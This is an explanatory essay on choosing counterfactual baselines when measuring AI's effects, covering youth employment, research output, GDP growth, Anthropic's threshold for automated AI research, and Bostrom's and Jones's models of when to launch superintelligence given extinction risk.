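### Comparing groups that nobody randomised

Most questions about AI and jobs can't be tested in a trial, because nobody can assign some occupations to have AI and others to go without it. Economists can instead compare exposed occupations, where AI can do much of the work, with occupations where it can do little. If young people's employment falls in the exposed occupations and holds up in the others, the gap could be an effect of AI, but it could also have other causes.

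This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which may not be true for young programmers. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic had reasons to stop hiring whether or not AI could write code. Checking that the groups moved together before 2022 doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of higher interest rates, because both shocks arrived at nearly the same time.

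Even the part of the gap that AI caused is not AI's total effect on employment. The table below gives invented numbers for two groups of young workers, each with 100 people employed at the start.

| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work now | 85 | 103 | −18 |
| People in work without AI | 93 | 101 | −8 |
| Effect of AI | −8 | +2 | −10 |

Without AI, interest rates would still have opened a gap of 8 between the exposed group and the comparison group. AI widened the gap to 18, partly because 2 people who would have become programmers took other jobs instead. They added 4 to the gap, since each counts as a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the comparison group, but they are still employed. AI therefore reduced the number of young people in work by 6, and a newspaper that attributed the whole gap to AI would report three times that number.

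The opposite mistake is also possible, because the comparison leaves out any effect that reaches both groups equally. If spending on data centres raised demand across the economy and put 3 more people in each group into work, the gap would stay the same, and a study of the gap would miss all 6 jobs.

Researchers can address some rival explanations by comparing exposed and unexposed workers inside the same company, since high interest rates affect the whole company. But rates could still hit a company's programmers harder than its nurses or cleaners, and the comparison doesn't account for people moving between occupations, the interference problem described above. An employment gap is reasonable evidence that something is happening to the exposed group, but estimating how many jobs were lost to AI requires a model of the rest of the labour market.

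### Letting the outcome choose the date

Comparisons over time also need the date each person started using AI. Usually nobody recorded it, so researchers infer it from what people produce, and that inference can itself create an apparent effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) studied whether researchers publish more after they start using large language models. They ran a detector of AI-written text on the summaries of scientists' preprints (papers put online before peer review) and counted each scientist as having adopted the models in the month of their first flagged preprint. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this rule would produce an apparent rise in output even if the detector flagged papers at random.

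Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability $p$. In a month with $n$ papers, the chance of at least one flag is

$$q(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.3, the chance that the detector flags at least one paper is 30 percent in a month with one paper and 76 percent in a month with four. The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be a busy one. The detector flagged nothing in the months before it, and such months tend to be quiet. The study uses the month just before adoption as its baseline, so it compares ordinary later months with an unusually quiet one.

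Renault and colleagues calculate the error for a scientist whose monthly output varies randomly around an average of $\mu$ papers (following a Poisson distribution, which is standard for such counts). The scientist produces an average of $\mu(1-p)$ papers in the month before the first flag and $\mu$ in the months after it. With $\mu = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, average output goes from 1.4 papers in the baseline month to about 2.7 in the month of the flag, then back to 2. Output therefore appears to rise by 43 percent between the baseline month and the months after the flag, even though the scientist's underlying average has not changed.

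They then repeated the original analysis on real data and got an average coefficient of 0.36 after adoption, or a rise of about 43 percent. The coefficient was 0.37 when they replaced the detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", and 0.30 when they used random flags. When they applied the detector to papers from before ChatGPT existed, they still got 0.11. In simulations with no effect, dating adoption by the first flag produced a statistically significant rise 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for random dates.

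Subtracting the 0.11 from the 0.36 would not give the effect of AI, because the false rise is larger when the detector flags more papers, and the detector flags fewer from the years before ChatGPT. Renault and colleagues argue that this pattern is not evidence that AI has increased scientific output. They don't claim that AI leaves output unchanged.

The same flaw could turn up outside science. A consultancy that counts a company as an "AI adopter" from the quarter when it announces a successful AI project will find that adopters do well. Researchers can avoid this by dating adoption from something that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the day a university bought licences for its staff.

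### Shares of economic growth

Ovide (2026) reported in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* that some economists said AI spending accounted for half or more of American growth in 2025, while others said its effect was minimal. Part of the disagreement comes from treating an accounting share as an effect.

Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). Without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

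The 0.1 percent is what remains after subtracting AI's contribution from total growth. It would be the growth rate in a world without the AI boom only if the money, workers and electricity that went into data centres would otherwise have added nothing to growth. Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, perhaps enough to make up about half of what AI contributed.

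Both of his growth figures roughly fit a total of 1.25 percent, so we can work out what his guess implies.

| | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Actual | 1.25% |
| Technology investment subtracted | 0.10% |
| Furman's guess for no AI boom | about 0.68% |

The effect of the boom is then a little under 0.6 percentage points, or 46 percent of growth instead of 92. Furman offered the figure of one half "in very rough terms", and a different guess would change the result considerably. But even a rough guess about how the resources would have been used is better than assuming they would have gone unused.

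Imports need a separate correction because GDP counts only domestic production. A server that an American company buys from abroad adds to investment but not to GDP. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, pointed to this when he said AI investment had "basically zero" effect on growth in 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, put technology investment at 50.2 percent of growth over the year, using the broadest definition and without subtracting imports.

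Federal Reserve economists gave a smaller figure for the first quarter. They estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 percent, or 35 percent of it, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and their parts took 0.45 points off growth in the same quarter.

Subtracting imports corrects the accounting, but the result is still a share. To measure the effect of AI investment, we also need to know what it displaced. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists expected AI investment of about $600 billion for the year, or about 2 percent of GDP. According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), they found that this investment displaces other technology investment and construction and raises companies' borrowing costs, though by less than one might expect.

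Even modest displacement can matter if most of the displaced spending would have gone to domestic production. Suppose that $80 of every $100 a company spends on data centres goes to imported equipment and $20 to domestic production, while $90 of every $100 spent on ordinary construction goes to domestic production. If $100 of AI investment displaces $10 of construction, domestic production rises by $11. If it displaces $30, domestic production falls by $7. The gain and loss cancel out when about $22 of construction is displaced. These invented figures leave out everything the data centres will produce later, which is the reason for building them.

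Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure that production. They imagine every data centre and AI laboratory in the United States on an island that sells AI services to everyone else and buys electricity and labour from them. The island's GDP in 2025 comes to about $250 billion, which is $164 billion of services plus $110 billion of new training, minus $23 billion for power and labour. Buying chips and building data centres, the spending behind Furman's 92 percent, adds nothing to this total because the island imports them.

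This is a better picture of the industry's size, but $250 billion isn't what the country would lose without AI. American passenger airlines, for example, have close to that much revenue. Without them, some people would take the train and others would stay home, and the loss could be well above or below what travelers now spend on tickets.

Korinek and McKelvey also adjust for quality. They estimate that the price of AI services of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year. With that adjustment, the island's GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 145 percent without it. If all the quality improvement had passed directly into final goods and services, it would have added 2 percentage points to American GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which they describe as an upper bound.

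Korinek and McKelvey's price index compares this year's AI with last year's. In a world without AI, a person would do the task or nobody would. A model that summarises a report for a sixteenth of last year's price is a large improvement on last year's model, but only a small improvement on having no model if the reader would otherwise have skimmed the report in two minutes. Korinek and McKelvey expect the relevant comparison to shift towards human wages as AI becomes able to do more of people's work.

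### AI's effect on AI research

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones, so AI may be speeding up AI progress. Measuring this requires estimating how fast progress would be without AI's help, which gets harder as that help increases.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, uses such a comparison in a threshold. In the version that took effect on 8 July, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating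 research.

Doubling a rate of progress has a precise meaning here, which is two years' progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a company uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows 9 times. Double that rate is not 18 times but 81, because a second year at the old pace would multiply the 9 by another 9. In general, if the baseline multiplies effective scale by $g$ each year and the actual figure is $G$, the speed-up is

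$$r = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}.$$

For $G = 81$ and $g = 9$, this gives 2. A company that mistook 18 for the threshold would announce a doubling when progress was only 1.3 times as fast.

If computing power still triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. But the company could also reach 81 with no help from AI, by using 27 times as much computing power while algorithmic efficiency triples as usual. This is why Anthropic asks what caused the progress as well as how fast it was.

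Making researchers twice as productive would fall well short. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress. Suppose that doubling researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 (an invented number), because experiments still have to wait for chips. Algorithms would then become about 4.7 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times, and effective scale would grow about 14 times. By the formula above, that is only 1.2 times the baseline rate.

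A trial like METR's is even further from this threshold. If AI halved the time that researchers spend on coding, and coding took up 40 percent of their day, the same work would take 80 percent as long, so they would get 25 percent more done. That would lead to a smaller increase in algorithmic progress, and a still smaller one in overall progress. A company could save a great deal of time on individual tasks long before its rate of progress doubled.

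Requiring progress to be double both the historical and the expected rate protects against a forecast that is too low. Suppose the fastest extended progress without AI was ninefold a year. If Anthropic expected sixfold progress, a 36-fold gain (6 × 6) would double the expected rate, but the historical comparison would still require 81-fold (9 × 9). If Anthropic expected 12-fold progress because more chips were coming, the threshold would be 144-fold (12 × 12).

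The phrase "without significant contributions from AI" plainly applies to the historical rate, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the expected rate. If the expected rate can include AI's help, it will rise as AI speeds up progress. Suppose progress without AI would be 9 times a year, AI raises it to 27 times, and Anthropic comes to expect 27. The next year progress reaches 243 times, which on a logarithmic scale is 2.5 times the rate without AI but only about 1.7 times the new expectation. On this reading, AI could more than double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold, as long as it did so gradually. The sensible reading is that both rates exclude AI's help.

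Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast progress would be without AI's contributions, which nobody can observe any more. It can look back to the last three generations of models that people built largely by themselves, but chips, budgets and staff have changed since then, and a dynamic baseline should include those changes. Anthropic could publish a year-by-year forecast of progress without AI's contributions, along with its assumptions about chips and staff. Outsiders could then check whether a later claim of "no doubling" reflected slow progress or a revised baseline.

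## Judging the long-run stakes against a future without advanced AI

AI's largest possible effects lie decades ahead, and we can't measure them with an experiment that withholds AI from half the world. To judge whether humanity should build AI far more capable than people, we have to describe a future without it, and it is easy to wrongly assume that this future would be safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligence (roughly, AI of that kind, though he declines to define it precisely) with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is unharmed. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering risky surgery, who still has heart disease after refusing the operation.

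### What a future without it contains

The baseline includes ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. These deaths affect the comparison only if AI could prevent them.

A future without advanced AI also includes other existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in what humanity could achieve. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total chance of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He estimated the chance at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals, 1 in 30 each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers of human origin, and 1 in 50 from other human causes. He gave 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 to all natural causes together.

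Ord's estimates of existential risk from everything except AI combine to a little under 9 percent a century, or about 0.09 percent a year. These are one person's rough judgments. They are also for a world in which AI develops, and advanced AI could change the other risks, for example by helping someone design a virus or helping doctors stop one. So leaving out the AI figure doesn't quite give the risk in a world without advanced AI.

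The comparison also needs a forecast of economic growth and medical progress. A static baseline would hold incomes and death rates at today's levels, although both have improved for a long time without superintelligence. They might keep improving, or growth might stall. A world without superintelligence would also still have narrower AI, some of which may help researchers find new drugs.

The comparison also depends on why nobody builds the technology. If it turns out to be technically impossible, the world goes on much as before. If governments ban it, they have to enforce the ban, and Bostrom lists several ways this could go badly. States might build an oppressive system of control, or development might continue secretly in the least cooperative countries. The world would also stay exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that a more advanced system might have reduced. An argument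 for a permanent ban has to account for these risks.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability $x$ of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

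$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent.

With a much smaller benefit, 60 years of remaining life instead of 40, the threshold is $1 - 40/60$, or 33 percent. The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the annual death rate without superintelligence and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch. The value of a year of life is $q_0$ in the first case and $q_1$ in the second. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so the formula compares the value of the life people would have anyway with the value of the life they would gain. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the 33 percent threshold would rise to 67 percent.

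The 40-year figure is global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30), rounded. This is a static baseline because it assumes death rates stay at today's levels. A dynamic baseline that includes continuing medical progress might give 50 or 60 years.

| Remaining life without superintelligence | Threshold if a successful launch gives 60 years | Threshold if it gives 1,400 years |
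|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 33% | 97% |
| 50 years | 17% | 96% |
| 60 years | 0% | 96% |

Each extra year in the baseline lowers the threshold by 1.7 percentage points if success gives 60 years, but by only 0.07 points if it gives 1,400. In the 60-year case, someone who puts the risk at 25 percent would launch with a baseline of 40 years and refuse with one of 50. If success gives 1,400 years, 35 times the 40-year baseline, a decade either way hardly matters, and the main question is whether the 1,400 years are believable.

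Ord's other risks make little difference here either, because ordinary death is by far the larger threat to people now alive. Adding 0.09 percent a year to the death rate both with and without superintelligence would cut the 1,400 years to a little over 600, but the threshold would only fall to 94 percent. If superintelligence removed those risks, the threshold would stay at 97 percent.

The baseline also differs from person to person. Suppose a successful launch gives everybody 20 extra years. An 80-year-old with 8 years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 71 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. The surgery analogy leaves out this conflict because it has only one patient.

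Adding a decade of life to the baseline hardly changes the 97 percent threshold, but adding a medical breakthrough could lower it substantially. Suppose researchers without superintelligence would find treatments as good as those it would provide, but in 20 years. With a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 61 percent of people now alive would live to benefit, and average remaining life without superintelligence would be about 865 years. The threshold would then be 38 percent. If the breakthrough had an even chance, the threshold would be 68 percent, and with a 1 in 10 chance it would be 91 percent.

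The constant death rate makes this baseline look worse than it should. Applied to 8 billion people, it gives 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number, so more people would live to see the breakthrough than the calculation implies. This error doesn't affect the simple model, which uses only averages.

Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-aging treatments could justify a much longer wait, and he models a sharp fall in death rates before launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are. In reply to critics who raised this, he has pointed out that longevity research has progressed slowly so far and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. Those are good reasons to assign a low probability, but even a fairly low one matters, as the figures above show. In his model, he credits superintelligence with the whole gain in life, but some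 of it may be deadweight, HM Treasury's term for something that would have happened anyway.

### Objections to the model

The model leaves out every option between launching now and never launching. Launching now could be far better than never launching and still much worse than launching in ten years, after more work on safety. Bostrom treats the simple model as a starting point and uses his later models to examine how long to wait. He also notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their 2025 book, seem to want superintelligence eventually. The 97 percent figure therefore applies to a choice that hardly anybody is considering. A government can't use it to decide whether to allow a launch this year, because the government could allow one later.

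A deeper objection is that the model counts only people now alive. If everyone dies, future generations never exist, and their lives are part of the baseline too. Suppose we value them at $F$ years for each person now alive, and assume that humanity survives unless the launch kills it. The condition becomes

$$x < \frac{1360}{1400 + F}.$$

The threshold falls to 49 percent if $F$ is 1,400 years, to 9 percent if it is 14,000, and to just under 1 percent if it is 140,000. Moderate concern for future people therefore changes the threshold far more than any plausible error in the 40-year figure.

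Background existential risk also matters. If future generations count for nearly everything, a longer life for the present generation barely matters, and the threshold is roughly the existential risk that superintelligence would remove. By Ord's figures, that is about 9 percent if superintelligence removes a century of other existential risks and then adds none of its own. If a future without superintelligence had no existential risk, the threshold would be close to zero.

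Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and leaves the wider analysis for later. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that this work "might never get done". He defends the choice by saying that a view limited to existing people may be one component of a better view, and that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future. His critics answer that existing people care about humanity's future, and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everybody now alive stayed happy. The critics seem right, because people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still give them some weight.

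Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that launching would then raise average life expectancy even if it were certain to kill 97 percent of people, since the remaining 3 percent would live 1,400 years and the average would be 42. Most people would find that monstrous. The critic added that a 97 percent chance of everyone dying is arguably worse, because if 97 percent of people died, the roughly 240 million survivors could have descendants.

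Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable and had only shown when life expectancy goes up. He also argued that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These are fair points, but they don't answer the objection about descendants, and the critic said the same problem affects the more elaborate models at lower levels of risk.

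In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom is angrier. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers will draw. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the rest may come too late. He also objects that the model measures well-being instead of what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

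Haggstrom gives no survey to support this, but reluctance to gamble with one's life is certainly common. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and he accounts for this by valuing later years of life less than earlier ones. With the central value he takes from health economics, and without discounting the future, the go/no-go thresholds fall from 97 to 93 percent and from 33 to 26 percent, still far above Haggstrom's 1 percent. If Haggstrom is right about what people would say, either they value more than the length of their own lives or they don't believe they would get the 1,400 years.

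Haggstrom's last criticism is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom has told another critic that in the surgery example the patient presumably decides, and that analysing the options can inform the decision whoever makes it. He also doubts that the real decision about superintelligence will be made in a fully legitimate way. The two positions are compatible. A patient can't give informed consent without knowing what happens if the surgeon doesn't operate, but a favourable estimate doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate without asking.

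### Growth against extinction

Economists have approached the same choice through living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the benefits of faster growth against a risk of human extinction. He begins with a simple model in which each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption in the model stays at today's level forever and there is no risk of extinction.

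The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich at a 33 percent risk of extinction. With $\gamma = 2$, well-being approaches a ceiling, and society should stop after about four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk. If the risk is 2 percent per year of use instead, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

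A world that never grows again is a harsh baseline, and it makes AI look better. Jones uses a more plausible one in his richer model, where consumption without AI grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. AI now carries a single risk of extinction, at the moment of adoption. The highest risk worth accepting is

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}},$$

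where $U$ is the total well-being of everyone alive now and later, with less weight on later years. It has the same form as Bostrom's threshold, with well-being in place of years of life.

The table shows this limit for $\gamma = 2$. The second row gives Jones's own results, and the other rows use his formula with different baselines.

| World without AI | Limit if AI raises growth to 10% | Limit if AI also brings mortality down to 0.5% |
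|---|---|---|
| No growth, 1% mortality | 12% | 34% |
| 2% growth, 1% mortality | 5% | 29% |
| 4% growth, 1% mortality | 2% | 27% |
| 2% growth, 0.5% mortality | 4% | 4% |

If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk changes by a factor of more than two depending on whether the baseline assumes stagnation or steady growth. If AI also halves mortality, baseline growth hardly matters, because at $\gamma = 2$ extra years of life are worth much more than extra consumption. The result then depends mainly on the assumption that medicine wouldn't have halved mortality anyway. If it would have, the acceptable risk drops from 29 percent to 4 percent.

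Jones leaves other extinction risks out of both the world with advanced AI and the world without it. Adding Ord's figure of 0.09 percent a year to both would leave the 5 percent limit almost unchanged, but if AI removed that risk, the limit would rise to about 9 percent. These other risks are therefore a reason to build advanced AI only to the extent that AI would reduce them.

Jones counts people not yet born, unlike Bostrom, but this doesn't always lead him to a more cautious conclusion. If he puts more weight on the future and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives, the limit for $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too. That result assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1 percent forever. If medicine caught up after a century, the limit would be about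 39 percent, nearly all of it due to the model's assumption that a century of higher mortality makes the population permanently smaller.

The objection to Bostrom's footnote also applies to Jones's models, and he raises it himself. In his models, a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to 10 percent of the population dying. He notes that many people would judge extinction to be worse, which could justify lower limits.

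*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) instead assumes that AI will arrive whatever happens, and compares spending on safety with spending nothing. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's central estimate assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which spending could eliminate. On those assumptions, he finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of cases, usually because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

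These figures don't show whether humanity would be better off without AI, since both worlds contain it. They also don't give the value of extra spending, because the baseline for that decision should include what companies and governments already spend on safety. Jones accounts for other existential risks only by suggesting that they would slightly reduce the value of the future, and he cites Ord for the view that they are small. On Ord's figures, they total about 0.9 percent over a decade, nearly as much as the AI risk in the calculation. These other risks would lower the value of making AI safer by only a percent or two, but the same reasoning could justify spending heavily to reduce them, especially on preventing engineered pandemics.

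## Comparing with slower progress

Hardly anyone can decide whether humanity ever builds superintelligence, but companies and governments can affect when it arrives. Judging their decisions means comparing them with slower AI progress or, if the proposal is to slow down, with progress at the present pace. Two people who support slowing down may have quite different worlds in mind.

### What slows down and what doesn't

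| What stops for a year | What carries on | What a comparison could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training at one company | Training at its rivals | The rivals may overtake it |
| Training of new models everywhere | Chip production and research on algorithms | Developers may catch up quickly afterwards |
| Release of new models | Training, and use of new models inside the companies | The public sees less of what AI can do |
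| Production of AI chips | Training on existing chips | Progress may slow only later |

Suppose every developer stops training new models for 12 months, while chip production and research on algorithms continue. With more chips and better methods, developers might then make a year's progress in three months (an invented figure). Fifteen months after the pause began, AI would be three months behind where it would have been without the pause, but it would have advanced four times as fast as usual in the last three months. Bostrom includes such an "overhang" in a list of 14 ways a pause could backfire.

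Several others depend on who slows development. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. A tightly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it might never end.

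A pause that comes too early may also lead people to conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped more. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and they don't simply add up, since the same pause can't both collapse early and become permanent.

Some policies slow AI as a side effect. Bostrom's examples are restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. An analyst comparing a data-centre tax with no tax should therefore count any delay to AI as an effect of the tax, even if the legislature only wanted the revenue.

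### How long waiting pays

Bostrom's simplest timing model shows how long people now alive should want to wait, if all they care about is the length of their own lives. Before launch, they die at a yearly rate $m_0$. After a successful launch, they die at a lower rate $m_1$. A launch at time $t$ kills everyone with probability $P(t) = p_0 e^{-kt}$, where $p_0$ is the risk today and $k$ is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Average remaining life is then

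$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards.

Now consider waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, everybody gets one more year of ordinary life. A fraction $m_0$ of people die, and each loses the $(1-P)/m_1$ years that a launch would have given them on average. The risk falls by $kP$, which is worth $kP/m_1$ years to each person. Waiting pays as long as

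$$1 + \frac{kP}{m_1} > \frac{m_0(1-P)}{m_1},$$

which is true until the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from $p_0$ to $P^*$, which is $t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0}{P^*}$, or zero if the risk is already below $P^*$. This matches the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A.

With the 40 and 1,400 years of remaining life from his go/no-go model, $m_0$ is 1/40 and $m_1$ is 1/1400. If $k$ is 0.1 and the risk today is 50 percent, people should wait about nine and a half years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. (Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years, because he defines progress of 10 percent a year slightly differently, which makes $k$ about 0.105.)

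| Wait | AI risk at launch | People now alive who die first | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 866 years |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 21% | 899 years |
| 15 years | 11% | 31% | 867 years |
| 20 years | 7% | 39% | 807 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 53% | 666 years |

Waiting either 5 or 15 years instead of 9.5 shortens average remaining life by only about 4 percent, but the AI risk is 30 percent after 5 years and 11 percent after 15. Anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations therefore has a good reason to choose the longer wait. A commenter on Bostrom's paper worked out a similar case, in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The best wait for people who consider only themselves is eight months. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations could wait 11 years,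 which by the formula cuts the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

If only humanity's survival matters, ordinary deaths don't count, and the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. In an earlier model of this kind by Binder, which Bostrom describes, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to $h/(h+k)$, where $h$ is the yearly risk from other causes and $k$ is the yearly rate at which the AI risk declines. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to about 0.09 percent a year, which gives a threshold of about 0.9 percent and a wait of 40 years.

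### The rate of safety progress

In Bostrom's model, the starting risk affects how long people should wait but not the risk at which they should launch. The rate of safety progress affects both. These are some of his results:

| Safety progress a year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
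| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31 years corrects a misprint. Bostrom's table has 14.3, but the same commenter calculated 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

Long waits make the most sense when safety progresses at an intermediate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the risk is extreme. If progress is very fast, the safety work is finished soon and a long wait is unnecessary.

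Some of these answers are sensitive to the discount rate. At a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately, but if people discount the future by 3 percent a year, they should wait 29 years. At progress of 10 percent a year, the same discounting only lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

Nobody has measured $k$, and its value depends on how AI development is slowed. If companies stop training new models but keep their safety teams, those teams have more time but only weaker systems to study. If companies train a new model and delay its release, the teams can work on the model whose safety is in question. If a company cuts its safety staff along with everyone else during a pause, $k$ could be close to zero. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore say what safety researchers would do with the time.

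Another commenter worried that counting only the interests of the living would lead to the same wait every year, so nobody would ever launch. This doesn't happen as long as safety improves. Five years into the example with a 50 percent starting risk, the risk is 30 percent and the remaining wait is about four and a half years. Bostrom thinks people might still procrastinate for other reasons, for example if whoever controls the launch is always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

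### If fewer people would die in the meantime

With a lower death rate before launch, fewer people die during each year of waiting. If $m_0$ were 1/80 instead of 1/40, as it might be if medicine improved without superintelligence, the threshold would fall from 19 to about 10 percent and the wait would grow to nearly 16 years.

The original 1/40 already overstates deaths over short waits. At the current rate of about 0.8 percent a year, the best wait would be about 20 years. The true figure is in between, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

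The best time to launch depends on age here too. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, but an 80-year-old with 8 years left should want to launch now.

The best launch date could therefore depend on how likely such medical progress is, and that estimate is missing. Bostrom writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because the extra deaths would be comparable to those from waiting less than ten years at today's rates. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cells marked "launch asap" in Bostrom's main tables rest on the implicit assumption that the chance of a breakthrough without superintelligence is close to zero.

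In the example with a 50 percent starting risk, though, a small chance of faster medical progress barely changes the best launch date if people must set the date in advance. A 1 in 10 chance that death rates immediately halve delays the best date from 9.5 years away to about 10, and an even chance delays it to about 12. Even a 1 in 10 chance that ordinary medicine immediately matches what superintelligence would offer adds only about a year. The objection is stronger if the launch date can change, because people could then wait to see how the medical research turns out.

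### The case for a late, short pause

Bostrom's more detailed model drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects moderate safety progress before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, a burst of progress once researchers can study that system, and diminishing returns after that.

In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year and at 5 percent for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it is 39 percent when the system arrives. Four months of study would bring it to 27 percent, another year to 20 percent, and the following five years only to 16 percent. Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two periods when the risk falls fastest. Across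 the eight scenarios, the best pause at this starting risk ranges from under four months to about four years.

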